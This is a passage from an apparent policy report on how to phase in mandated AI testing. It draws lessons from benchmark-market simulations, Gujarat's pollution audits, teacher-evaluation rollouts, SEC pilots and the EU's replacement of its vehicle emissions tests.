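Later work partly supports the critics. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran laboratory markets to test whether participants would stay with an inferior product, and found no case of it. They place the danger "more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace", in a passage quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). Spulber (2008) recalls that the European Commission predicted that Microsoft's Media Player would dominate its rivals, and was badly wrong.

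This evidence comes from markets, where dissatisfied users can leave and the seller of a better product can profit by winning them over. AI developers were in this position with SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI was free to drop. A firm under a testing mandate cannot abandon the official test, however poor it is, and the inventor of a better test has few customers while the law requires the official one. The critics' findings about keyboards are therefore less reassuring when applied to mandates. Their standard of proof still applies, though. To show that a test is entrenched, and not merely old and imperfect, someone has to establish through an independent check that a replacement would be better by enough to justify the change.

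### Experiments that neighbours can copy

A country can also learn about a test by letting its states or provinces try different versions. Justice Louis Brandeis praised this feature of American federalism in 1932, writing that a single state could serve as a laboratory without risk to the others. But as Callander and Harstad (2015) note in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, an experiment costs money, and if it succeeds, the neighbours can copy it without paying.

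The model has two districts and three stages. Each district first chooses a policy, represented as a point on a line. Each then decides whether to pay for an experiment that may make its policy work better. After seeing both results, each district either keeps its own policy or adopts its neighbour's. The districts have different needs, so a borrowed policy fits a district less well than one it designed itself.

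For AI, the two ends of the line might be tests suited to medical chatbots and to coding agents, with one state closer to each end. Copying is useful only if one state's experiment succeeds and the other's fails. Because this may happen, the two states would do best together if each moved its experiment somewhat towards the other's needs, so that a success would be useful to both.

Left to themselves, states may deliberately design experiments that their neighbours will not want to copy, even if those experiments are not quite what they want themselves. Each state wants its neighbour to experiment too, since a second experiment might succeed where its own fails. But if its own experiment would suit the neighbour well, the neighbour can save its money and wait for the result. Callander summarises the attitude as "We just don't care that much about each other" (quoted in Stanford's account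 of the research, Andrews 2015).

The working-paper version, Callander and Harstad's *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2013), gives formulas for the case in which the cost of a poor fit rises with the square of the distance. Let h be the distance between the two states' needs, r the chance that an experiment succeeds and c its cost. With the simplest scaling, the distance between the two experiments is

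- h[1 − 2r(1 − r)] in the arrangement that is best for both states;
- 2[c − r(1 − r)] / (hr²) when the states act separately and each must deter the other from free-riding.

When r = 0.5, c = 0.3 and h = 0.5, the two states should place their experiments 0.25 apart, but they place them 0.8 apart. If the states are more alike, with h = 0.4, the distance grows to 1.0, because similar states can copy each other more easily and must move their experiments farther apart to prevent it. If they are even more alike, one experiments and the other waits. Very different states each run the experiment that suits them, but learn little from each other.

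Callander and Harstad's remedy is for a central government to later impose one policy on all the states. Expecting this, the states compete to have their own policy chosen, which can lead them to experiment more and to pick policies that other states could accept. In the symmetrical case, the prospect of a single policy makes them more willing to experiment if each experiment has a less than even chance of success, and less willing if the chance is better than even. The drawback is that a state may have to give up a policy that works well for it. Andrews reports that Callander's example of a centrally imposed policy is the Affordable Care Act, for which Congress drew on a health insurance reform in Massachusetts.

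In *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, however, Strumpf (2002) found that free-riding can encourage variety, since a local government learns more by trying something new than by repeating its neighbour's experiment. In his model, a central government can try only one policy at a time.

For a testing mandate, the most doubtful assumption in Callander and Harstad's model is that everyone can see which experiments have succeeded. A state may report success with an AI test that has a hidden fault, and the central government's later decision would then spread that fault to the whole country. Phasing in a mandate state by state therefore works best if the states agree beforehand on how to judge their tests and someone else does the judging.

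### A simulation of the AI evaluation market

One recent model deals with AI tests directly. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI developers, a body that runs benchmarks, a regulator, news media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds, each representing a month. The developers, funders and regulator made their decisions using language models in one version and fixed rules in another.

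Each simulated AI model has six abilities, such as reasoning, coding and safety. Benchmarks weight these abilities differently than customers do. Developers see their scores, infer what the benchmarks reward and invest accordingly. The researchers measured the gap between a model's score on a benchmark and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs that benchmark most closely matched.

The simulation compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions and weights developers cannot see. When language models made the decisions, secrecy narrowed the gap between scores and actual ability on ten of 13 benchmarks. Contrary to what one would expect, it widened the gap on the other three, which covered following instructions, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning, and did so in all ten runs.

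The clinical benchmark shows how this can happen. It was meant mainly to measure medical knowledge, but developers had invested more in reasoning because most of the other benchmarks rewarded it. The private version used somewhat different weights from the public one, giving reasoning more credit. Scores rose even though the models had not become more useful to doctors. In a control condition, the researchers hid the benchmarks but left the weights unchanged, and the consistent pattern disappeared.

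When the researchers applied the private weights to the models' abilities at the end of a simulation run, they got the direction of the change right on all 13 benchmarks, but when they used the abilities from the start, they got it wrong on three. Someone who assessed the private benchmarks before developers had responded to the market would therefore have misjudged nearly a quarter of them, and a short pilot could mislead a regulator in the same way.

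Dave and colleagues did not compare staged and simultaneous rollouts. They describe how others could use the simulation to study audits and transparency laws, but they have not run those studies. They chose the benchmarks' weights and defined customer satisfaction by formula. They present the results as hypotheses to test on real leaderboards. When they started the simulation with a different set of benchmarks, the clinical and legal gaps no longer widened in the rule-based version.

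### A worked example

The following example combines the value of early learning with the cost of late replacement. The numbers are invented for illustration, and the units are arbitrary.

A government has an evaluation method that is faulty with probability p = 0.5. Each time someone uses the method, there is a chance q = 0.05 that the fault comes to light. The government can apply the mandate to everyone, which gives 40 uses, or run a pilot with eight uses first. The chance of detecting a fault in n uses is

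D = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

This gives D_b = 0.87 for the full rollout and D_s = 0.34 for the pilot. The other quantities are as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| K | Cost of replacing the method after full adoption | 40 |
| k | Cost of replacing it during the pilot | 5 |
| L | Harm from a fault that nobody detects | 100 |
| V | Value of full coverage by a sound test during the pilot period | 20 |
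| s | Share of that coverage which the pilot provides | 0.2 |

If the government acts at once, it loses nothing when the method is sound. When the method is faulty, the government pays either for a late replacement or for the undetected harm:

Loss at once = p[D_b K + (1 − D_b)L] = 0.5 × (34.9 + 12.9) = 23.9.

If it runs a pilot first, a fault may come to light cheaply. Otherwise the method goes into full use and the government faces the same risks as before. There is also a cost when the method is sound, because most of the industry goes without a good test while the pilot runs:

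Loss staged = p[D_s k + (1 − D_s)(D_b K + (1 − D_b)L)] + (1 − p)(1 − s)V = 16.7 + 8.0 = 24.7.

The two approaches lead to almost equal losses. The pilot lowers the expected loss due to a faulty method from 23.9 to 16.7, but the delay adds 8.0, slightly more than that reduction. The next table shows how the losses change under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Loss at once | Loss staged |
|---|---|---|
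| Starting values | 23.9 | 24.7 |
| Independent checks raise q to 0.30 in the pilot | 23.9 | 11.7 |
| The same checks in the pilot, and V = 60 | 23.9 | 27.7 |
| Starting values, but the government corrects only half of the faults found after full adoption | 36.9 | 33.3 |
| Starting values, but the fault cannot appear in the pilot | 23.9 | 31.9 |
| Independent checks raise q to 0.30 in both the pilot and full use | 20.0 | 11.5 |

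Independent checks in the pilot make the largest difference. With q at 0.30, eight uses reveal a fault 94 per cent of the time, more often than 40 uses do at the original rate. The last row shows that the same checks help a full rollout much less. They find nearly every fault there too, but the government still has to pay 40 to replace the method each time.

Even with these good checks, the pilot is worth its delay only while V stays below about 50. When V rises to 60, acting at once is better again. V could be that high because the danger is urgent or because the pilot drags on. A government that expects a serious AI accident within a year therefore has more reason to skip the pilot than one facing a slower danger.

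In the fourth row, the government no longer corrects every fault it finds, because objections from firms and auditors block half of the corrections after full adoption. Each blocked correction adds the same loss as an unnoticed fault. Both losses rise, but the loss from acting at once rises more, because the pilot settles a third of the faulty cases before firms and auditors have much to defend. Staging then produces the smaller loss even without better checks. In the fifth row, the method has a pressure fault, so the pilot finds nothing and the delay adds to the loss without any benefit.

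Some of the example's simplifications favour staging. It applies the full cost of 40 to any fault found after general adoption, although a fault found in the first week would cost less to correct. It also gives a faulty test no value, whereas a real one might still catch some dangerous systems during the months when a pilot would have left them untested. The only mistake a pilot can make in the example is to miss a fault, but real pilots have sometimes led governments to a wrong conclusion.

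For both approaches, the formula also assumes that each use is an independent chance to notice the fault. If the same few auditors follow the same instructions, they may overlook the same thing 40 times, and the true chance of detection will be well below 0.87. A mandate that covers only frontier developers may take years to reach 40 uses.

Finally, the example assumes the replacement is sound, but SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified, was faulty. If a replacement is as likely to be faulty as the original, a government may have to pay for several in a row, and the difference between paying 5 and paying 40 each time matters more.

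## What experiments and pilots in public policy have shown

Independent checks made the largest difference in the worked example, but its detection rates were guesses. Field experiments have measured some detection rates. Economists have randomly assigned factories and schools to different inspection systems, and have tracked policies as they expanded from a first trial to a whole country. None of the studies below compared a staged rollout with a simultaneous one, but they show how faults in an inspection system are discovered and how a pilot can mislead the government that runs it.

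### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit by an outside firm. The state's High Court imposed the requirement because official inspections had failed to control pollution. Auditors visit each plant in three seasons of the year, measure the pollutants in its smoke and wastewater, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper, the system had safeguards that required audit teams to renew their certificates every two years, limited them to 15 plants a year, and barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

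Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another arrangement together with the board. They studied 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system in 2009 and 2010. For the others the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
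- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees, which was too little to cover the required measurements at most of them.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
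- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, again without warning. The researchers could then compare ordinary auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions.

Ordinary auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Of the auditors' readings, 73 per cent were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with only 19 per cent of the engineers'. A reading just under the limit shows compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the ordinary auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

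The new arrangement cut such false readings by about 80 per cent. Some cheating probably continued, since auditors still reported 39 per cent of their particle readings just below the limit, against 14 per cent for the engineers. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not simply come from better auditors joining it. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), or 28 per cent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by the economists' own research network. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed.

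The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The back-checks were also hard to evade. If engineers have a 20 per cent chance of repeating each reading, they have an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of repeating at least one of an auditor's ten false readings.

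Almost everyone involved had distrusted the audits beforehand. The board's staff gave the reports little more than a formal review, and factory owners went to court to have the audit requirement abolished, complaining that the board did not follow up on the reports. The audits had been in general use for thirteen years without anyone measuring the fault, and back-checks at a few hundred plants measured it within two years. This supports the worked example's result that a good independent check can reveal more than many uses.

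However, the back-checks could catch only false readings, because the engineers measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same places and with the same technology. The engineers would not have noticed if the board had chosen the wrong pollutants or set a limit too high. An outside laboratory could run a similar check for AI by repeating the official test on the same model. It would catch a developer or auditor who reported false scores, without having to visit anyone, as long as the developer kept the exact version and settings. But it would not detect broken test problems like those in SWE-Bench Pro.

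The finding about payment should stay valid for longer than any finding about a particular AI test, because an auditor who hopes for more work from a client has a reason to please that client, whichever model the client has just released. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. Random assignment would also be harder in AI, because few organisations can examine the most capable models, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment.

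### What Gujarat adopted

The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012. The High Court also had to approve them because it had created the audit system, and it did not do so until 2015. The board then introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state. Software picks the auditor, so neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice. J-PAL's press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that the new guidelines also required someone to double-check the auditors' work.

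The board did not carry out that part as planned. 3ie, which had supported the experiment, reports in its review *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the board's staff were still reading the audit reports themselves that year and sent nobody to repeat the measurements. A former official said the board had adopted the feasible suggestions and kept the rest for later. Nobody gave a reason for the delay, but 3ie suggests it may have been due to a shortage of staff or money, or to the influence of existing auditors.

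Gujarat therefore kept the parts of the package it could build into software and left out the independent check. Nobody has measured how well the remaining parts work alone. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the parts depend on each other, since a plant can still pay an auditor on the side if nobody repeats the readings. Of the three conditions for exposing a fault, the experiment met the first two (there was a signal, and someone looked for it). It only partly met the third, even though the board had helped run the study and wanted to act on it.

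Officials in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered versions of Gujarat's scheme, but neither state adopted one. Neither state had a body of auditors to assign, and the law there required only that firms certify their own compliance. In August 2025, ten years after Gujarat's reform, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules under which auditors are to be assigned at random. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's report prevails.

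In Gujarat, six years passed between the start of the experiment and the reform. That delay was tolerable for measuring smoke, because the plants and pollutants stayed much the same. The AI test SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, was in use for only 18 months. A regulator that took six years to act on a pilot of an AI test would be correcting a test that was long obsolete. It therefore needs the power to change the method without returning to a court or legislature each time.

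The board later turned another rollout into an experiment. In Surat, 344 factories that burn solid fuel already had devices that sent live readings of their emissions. Half of them, chosen at random, joined a market in pollution permits first. J-PAL reports that these factories cut emissions by 20 to 30 per cent relative to those that had to wait, and that the board then began to extend the market to other industrial areas. A government that intends to phase in a mandate anyway can get this kind of evidence cheaply by drawing lots to decide who goes first and measuring both groups before the second one joins.

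### Teacher evaluation in Chicago

For nearly 40 years, principals in Chicago rated teachers with a checklist that hardly distinguished between them. Some 93 per cent of teachers received one of the top two ratings, while 66 per cent of the city's schools failed to meet state standards. In 2008 the district began to pilot a replacement. Principals watched each teacher's lessons twice a year, graded ten areas of practice on a four-point scale and discussed the results with the teacher. The district and the teachers' union could not agree on how the grades should affect teachers without tenure, so the district went ahead without using them for decisions about those teachers, much as in a report-only period.

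The district chose four of its 17 areas and drew lots among the elementary schools there. Forty-four schools started in the autumn of 2008, and another 48 started a year later. Steinberg and Sartain compared the two groups in *Does Teacher Evaluation Improve School Performance?* (2015). After one year, reading results in the first group were 0.10 standard deviations higher than in the schools still waiting. The difference in mathematics was half as large and could have been due to chance.

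The second group did not make a similar gain when it joined the new system, which suggests that the system did not work equally well in both groups. The gap in reading stayed at about 0.12 standard deviations for the next two years, although by the third year the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

The likely explanation is that the second group received a weaker version of the programme. Principals in the first group had about 50 hours of training and support in their first year, while those in the second had two days of training. The first group also received reports comparing the grades they gave teachers with the grades trained outside observers gave the same teachers. One of the project's managers told Steinberg and Sartain that staff and money had fallen sharply between the two years. The researchers had not randomised the amount of training, so they could not prove that it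 caused the difference. Even in the first group, most of the benefit went to schools with better results and less poverty.

A staged rollout of an AI testing mandate could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a regulator's own specialists test five developers' models in the first year, and newly trained auditors test 50 in the third. Even if the rules are identical, the early results show only how the test works when specialists run it. To find out more, the regulator could give some of the first participants only as much help as it can provide later, and compare their results with the others'.

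Chicago's schedule also meant that the lottery gave a clean estimate of only the first year's effect, because no randomly chosen schools remained without the programme once the second group had joined. A longer gap between stages would allow a longer comparison, but AI models would have changed by the end of it.

### Teacher evaluation across the United States

While researchers were still studying the early city schemes, the federal government encouraged the whole country to adopt similar ones, partly through a $4.35 billion grant programme. Between 2009 and 2017, 44 states and Washington, DC, reformed how they evaluated teachers. In *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale*, Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect by comparing changes in states that had introduced the reforms with changes in states that had not yet done so or never did.

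They found no average effect. Their estimates rule out improvements as small as 0.017 standard deviations in test scores and 1.2 percentage points in high school graduation and college enrolment. The test-score figure is not directly comparable with Chicago's 0.10, which is measured relative to the differences between schools in the study, but the national effect was close to zero on any scale.

Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues' working-paper version, *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (2023), also examined whether states that had followed expert advice more closely got better results. The researchers counted how many of ten recommended features each state required, such as at least two observations per teacher. States that required more of them generally did no better. Fewer than 1 per cent of teachers nationally received an unsatisfactory rating, so the new systems often had the same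 weakness as the checklists they replaced.

Two states and four school districts did seem to show gains, of about 0.09 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.07 in reading. A policy organisation had named these six as exemplary in 2018, partly for their good results. Anyone who looked only at those places would have concluded that the reforms worked.

Bleiberg and colleagues offer five explanations for the national result:

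- Teachers' unions and some state politicians opposed the reforms.
- Federal officials had little control over what thousands of local school districts did.
- Districts lacked the money for specialist observers and gave the work to principals, many of whom could not give useful advice on every subject.
- The places that went first, such as Washington, DC, were unlike the rest of the country.
- Teachers faced more risk of losing their jobs without any increase in pay.

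These explanations draw mainly on other research, and the study could not establish how much each mattered. The absence of an effect on pupils also does not prove that the ratings were inaccurate, because a principal can judge a lesson correctly and then do nothing useful with the judgement. Similarly, an AI test can be valid while the mandate built on it achieves little, so a regulator has to check the accuracy of the test and the effect of the mandate separately.

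The states introduced their reforms at different times but gained little from doing so. Thirteen acted in 2014 alone, and the national study appeared only after the last state had acted. The researchers roughly estimated that schools were spending about $2 billion a year on the systems. Phasing in a mandate over several years helps catch a fault in time only if someone analyses the early results before the next group has to start.

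### Two experiments by the US securities regulator

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, used a pilot to decide whether to keep its restrictions on short selling, in which an investor sells borrowed shares hoping to buy them back for less. Under these restrictions, which dated from 1938, investors broadly could not sell a share short while its price was falling. In 2004 the SEC adopted Regulation SHO, which let it suspend such restrictions for selected shares. Its staff took an index of about 3,000 large American companies, ranked the shares in each market by trading volume and picked every third one. From May 2005 the price restrictions no longer applied to these shares but stayed in force for the others.

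This was close to random selection, because a share's place in the count had nothing to do with how it would respond. Diether, Lee and Werner (2009), in *It's SHO Time!*, found that short selling increased in the pilot shares while their daily returns and volatility hardly changed. The SEC's economists also found little evidence of harm, and in July 2007 the SEC abolished the restrictions for all shares.

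After the financial crisis that followed, many companies and politicians wanted the restrictions on short selling back. In 2010 the SEC adopted a narrower version, which applies once a share has fallen by 10 per cent in a day. The pilot had taken place in calm markets, so it offered little evidence about a panic. Piloting an AI test during a quiet year may likewise fail to show how well the test works when criminals are searching hard for weaknesses.

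In December 2018 the SEC approved another experiment, on the fees that stock exchanges charge. Many exchanges charge traders who accept an existing offer and pay a rebate to those who post one. The SEC wanted to know whether rebates led brokers to choose an exchange for their own benefit rather than their clients'. It planned to lower the maximum fee for one group of 730 stocks, ban rebates for a second group of the same size, and leave the remaining stocks alone for comparison.

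Several exchanges sued, and in June 2020 a federal appeals court in Washington struck the pilot down. The court ruled that Congress had not authorised the SEC to impose a costly programme on exchanges merely to gather data that might show whether a new rule was needed.

The short-sale pilot removed a restriction, while the fee pilot would have added restrictions. A compulsory pilot of an AI test also adds a burden, so developers might challenge it on similar grounds. The ruling concerned one American statute and has no force in other countries. In the United States, Congress could avoid the problem by authorizing compulsory pilots in the law that creates the mandate. Without that power, a regulator has to rely on volunteers, who may differ from other developers in ways that affect the result.

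### Who takes part in a pilot

China's central government often tries a policy in a few places before deciding whether to apply it nationally. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, collected 633 such experiments from 1980 to 2020. In more than 80 per cent of them, the test sites were more economically developed than the country as a whole. Local politicians also put extra resources into making the experiments succeed, because success could help their careers. Other places did not match this effort when the policy became national.

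The central government did not fully allow for either problem. Wang and Yang found, for example, that policies were more likely to go national when their test sites had received a windfall from land sales during the trial. Officials in Beijing apparently credited the policy with results that were due to the windfall.

Even well-designed experiments can mislead if the places that take part are unrepresentative. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) examined 111 randomised trials in which electricity and gas suppliers tested reports comparing households' energy use with their neighbours'. The reports came from the American company Opower, and the trials involved 8.6 million households. The first ten trials predicted substantially larger energy savings than the next 101 delivered, even after Allcott adjusted for detailed data on the households.

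The suppliers that joined first tended to serve areas where people cared more about the environment and responded more strongly. They also began with customers who used a lot of energy and could most easily cut back. Allcott called the resulting error site-selection bias. Randomising within each site does not remove this bias, nor does repeating the trial at ten similar sites.

In a pilot of an AI test, this bias would probably hide faults in the test. The developers most likely to volunteer have experienced safety staff and expect to pass. Suppose the test gives wrong results for companies without such staff because they misunderstand its instructions. Suppose also that these companies make up 40 per cent of the industry but only 10 per cent of the likely volunteers. A pilot with eight volunteers would then have a 57 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁸), compared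 with 98 per cent for a pilot with eight companies drawn at random from the industry (1 − 0.6⁸).

AI developers in a testing pilot would probably make an extra effort, as the Chinese officials did. A developer that knows its results may influence the final law can assign its best engineers to the pilot, and the regulator will then underestimate what compliance costs an ordinary company. Anyone reading the results of a pilot, including the one American insurance regulators have run for an AI assessment tool, therefore needs to know who declined to take part as well as who accepted.

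### What makes a pilot informative

These cases suggest that an informative pilot needs representative participants, a comparison group, an independent check and a decision rule that the regulator sets beforehand. All four are harder to arrange for AI tests than for factories or schools, though there are sometimes workarounds.

If the law allows it, a regulator can get representative participants by drawing them at random from everyone the mandate will cover. If it has to use volunteers, it can at least recruit some small or inexperienced companies and pay part of their costs. It should also include models that it expects to fail, because a pilot in which every model passes doesn't show whether the test can recognise a dangerous one.

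A mandate that covers only frontier developers leaves too few companies for a reliable comparison group. Suppose there are six, and a regulator draws three by lot to take a new test. Even if all three later had fewer safety incidents than the other three, the evidence would be weak, because there are only 20 ways to choose three companies from six and luck alone would produce that result one time in 20. No outcome could be clearer than that. The SEC avoided this problem by experimenting on thousands of shares rather than a handful of exchanges. An AI regulator could likewise randomise something more numerous, such as which auditor examines each model or which version of a question each model receives. This would reveal inconsistent auditors and badly worded questions, but not whether the mandate makes developers safer.

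Licence terms can prohibit independent checks of an AI system. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent American law school that nearly signed a licence for an AI product that barred the school from conducting any "test or review" of the system. The parties removed the clause only after last-minute negotiations. A law that establishes a pilot should override such clauses and fund both repeats of the official test and a test of a different design.

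The decision rule matters because people who have spent a year on a pilot will be tempted to read a mixed result as a success. Ho and colleagues mention a leading law firm that, according to press reports, tried an AI assistant for more than a year without rigorously measuring whether it made the lawyers more productive. A regulator could announce in advance that it will abandon a test if more than 5 per cent of its passes are wrong. It would then need to recheck about 60 passes, chosen at random. If 5 per cent of all passes were wrong, the chance of finding no errors among the 60 would be less than 5 per cent (0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046), so finding none would be good evidence that the true rate was lower.

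The result would apply only to the models in the pilot. Ho and colleagues explain that American federal agencies must already test AI systems for high-impact decisions before using them, in conditions that reflect the real world, and then monitor them for changes in how they work. Regulators could similarly monitor the test itself by rechecking a new sample of 60 passes, under the same 5 per cent rule, whenever a new generation of models appears.

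## Vehicle emissions tests: a faulty test and its phased replacement

Before a manufacturer can sell a new car model in the European Union, a national authority must approve it, based partly on the results of a laboratory emissions test. That test was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) from the early 1990s until 2017. It made cars look more economical than they were, and the error grew from at least 2001. The EU then phased in two replacements, a new laboratory test and a test on public roads. Since 2021 it has collected fuel readings from ordinary cars, which show how well the new laboratory test works.

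### The old laboratory test

In the NEDC, a car stood on rollers while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds for just under 20 minutes, covering 11 km. One section, repeated four times, imitated slow city traffic, and a faster section briefly reached 120 km/h. The average speed was about 34 km/h, the car stood still for roughly a quarter of the time, and the driver took 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h from rest. The air conditioning stayed off. Analysers measured the carbon dioxide (CO₂) in the exhaust, which the laboratory used to calculate fuel consumption. They also measured pollutants such as nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs.

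Such gentle driving explains why cars used more fuel on the road than in the test, but not why the gap widened, because the pattern of speeds stayed the same. Much of the growth came from manufacturers learning to use the freedom the rules left them. For example, they set the resistance of the rollers by timing how quickly a car slowed down on a track, and they could prepare that car with special tyres and tape over the gaps in its bodywork. They also fitted technology that saved more fuel in the test than on the road, such as systems that switch off the engine at a standstill. Much of this was legal, and it became more profitable after 2009, when the EU limited the average CO₂ emissions of each manufacturer's new cars and used the test results to check compliance.

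The gap is the percentage by which CO₂ emissions on the road exceeded the official figure. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, measured it with fuel records from company fleets, fuel cards and websites where drivers log their fuel purchases. The table gives the results from the 2016, 2017 and 2019 editions of ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* and from another ICCT report, *On the way to 'real-world' CO₂ values?* by Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026).

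| Publication | Data | Gap for cars from 2001 | Gap for later cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCT, 2016 edition | About 1 million vehicles, 13 sources | 9% | 42% (2015) |
| ICCT, 2017 edition | About 1.1 million vehicles, 14 sources | 9% | 42% (2016) |
| ICCT, 2019 edition | About 1.3 million vehicles, 15 sources | 8% | 39% (2017) |
| Díaz and colleagues | About 302,000 cars, one German website | 4% | 37% (2016) |

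The estimates differ because each covers a different mix of cars and drivers, but all of them rise steeply. With a gap of 40 per cent, a car with an official consumption of 5 litres per 100 km actually uses 7. The average new car's official emissions were 170 grams of CO₂ per km in 2001, according to a fact sheet from ICCT (2016), and about 119 in 2017, a fall of 30 per cent. After correction for gaps of 8 per cent in 2001 and 39 per cent in 2017, the fall is only about 10 per cent.

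ICCT published its first comparison in 2012, five years before the replacement began. By then fleet limits, car taxes and subsidies depended on figures from the old test, the NEDC. The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) explains that officials expected the same petrol or diesel car to have a CO₂ figure 21 per cent higher on the new test. An abrupt switch would have tightened every manufacturer's CO₂ limit and raised many drivers' taxes. The EU therefore converted the new results into NEDC equivalents until 2020, and manufacturers had to meet limits based on the old test for three years after the new one was introduced.

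### How outsiders found the diesel cheating

The NEDC was even less reliable for NOx. The Commission's own research centre fitted portable analysers to diesel cars and reported in 2011 that the cars emitted two to four times the legal limit on the road. In 2014 an ICCT review of 15 newer diesel cars found that their emissions averaged about seven times the limit. National authorities kept approving diesel cars based on the laboratory test.

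Proof of deliberate cheating came from the United States. In 2013 ICCT hired engineers at West Virginia University to test a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. It expected good results because American NOx limits were stricter than European ones. It hoped to show that Europe's diesels could be cleaner. The engineers drove the cars around California with analysers on board, and took the Passat to Seattle and back. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens passed when they were tested on rollers in a laboratory.

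The engineers published these results in May 2014. When Californian and federal regulators asked for an explanation, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. Californian officials retested the cars in 2015 and still found excess emissions. The regulators then refused to approve the next year's models, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software detected the laboratory test. On 18 September the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of violations involving about 482,000 cars. Volkswagen soon put the worldwide number at about 11 million.

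Repeating the official test, even honestly, would have revealed nothing. The discovery required a differently designed test, run by people Volkswagen did not pay. Volkswagen still took 16 months after the results were published to admit what it had done, and did so only when regulators blocked its sales.

European governments and independent groups then ran more road tests. ICCT's *Road Tested* combined the results for 541 diesel cars of 145 of the most popular European models. Officials had known since 2011 that diesel cars exceeded the limit on the road, so the scandal mattered mainly because it put political pressure on governments to act.

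### The on-road test

In the EU's on-road test, called Real Driving Emissions (RDE), a technician attaches a portable analyser to the car and drives it in ordinary traffic for 90 to 120 minutes, covering roughly equal distances in town, on country roads and on motorways. Traffic, weather and hills vary between drives, so a manufacturer cannot tune a car to one fixed pattern. The test sets limits for NOx and soot particles but not for CO₂.

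The EU phased in its Real Driving Emissions (RDE) test by changing both the consequences of the test and the types of car it covered. From 2016, manufacturers had to measure and report the on-road emissions of new models, but no car could fail. The EU then introduced on-road limits, which were at first well above the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per km for diesel cars.

| Stage | New models | All new cars | Permitted multiple of the limit | Permitted NOx, diesel (mg/km) |
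|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report-only | 2016 | – | None | No maximum |
| First limit | September 2017 | September 2019 | 2.1 | 168 |
| Second limit | January 2020 | January 2021 | 1.43 | 114 |
| Third limit | September 2023 | September 2024 | 1.1 | 88 |

The multiples gave manufacturers time to redesign their cars and allowed for the lower accuracy of portable analysers. As the instruments improved, the Commission reduced this allowance, cutting the second multiple from 1.5 to 1.43 before it took effect.

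The report-only period gave manufacturers and authorities practice with the equipment. It came too late to influence the first two multiples, 2.1 and 1.5, because national governments had agreed on them in October 2015. A report-only period for an AI test would have the same weakness if the law fixed the pass mark before any results arrived.

The cities of Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the multiples in court, arguing that the Commission had no power to relax a limit that the European Parliament and national governments had set in law. The EU's General Court agreed in December 2018 and annulled part of the regulation. Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed (notice of the Court of Justice of the EU, *Joined Cases C-177/19 P to C-179/19 P*, 2022), and the multiples stayed in force in the meantime.

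On 13 January 2022 the Court of Justice overturned the judgment and declared the cities' case inadmissible, according to Agence Europe's *Court rules inadmissible action of three European capitals against EU law*. It held that the regulation did not directly affect the cities' powers, so it never decided whether the multiples were lawful. By then the first multiple had expired. Legislators who want an AI regulator to relax a pass mark temporarily can avoid such a dispute by granting that power in the law.

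### The new laboratory test

The Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) replaced the NEDC as the laboratory test. It lasts 30 minutes, covers 23 km and reaches speeds above 130 km/h, and it has stricter rules on how manufacturers may prepare a car. Díaz and colleagues report that the test applied to new models from September 2017, to nearly all new cars from September 2018, and to larger vans a year later.

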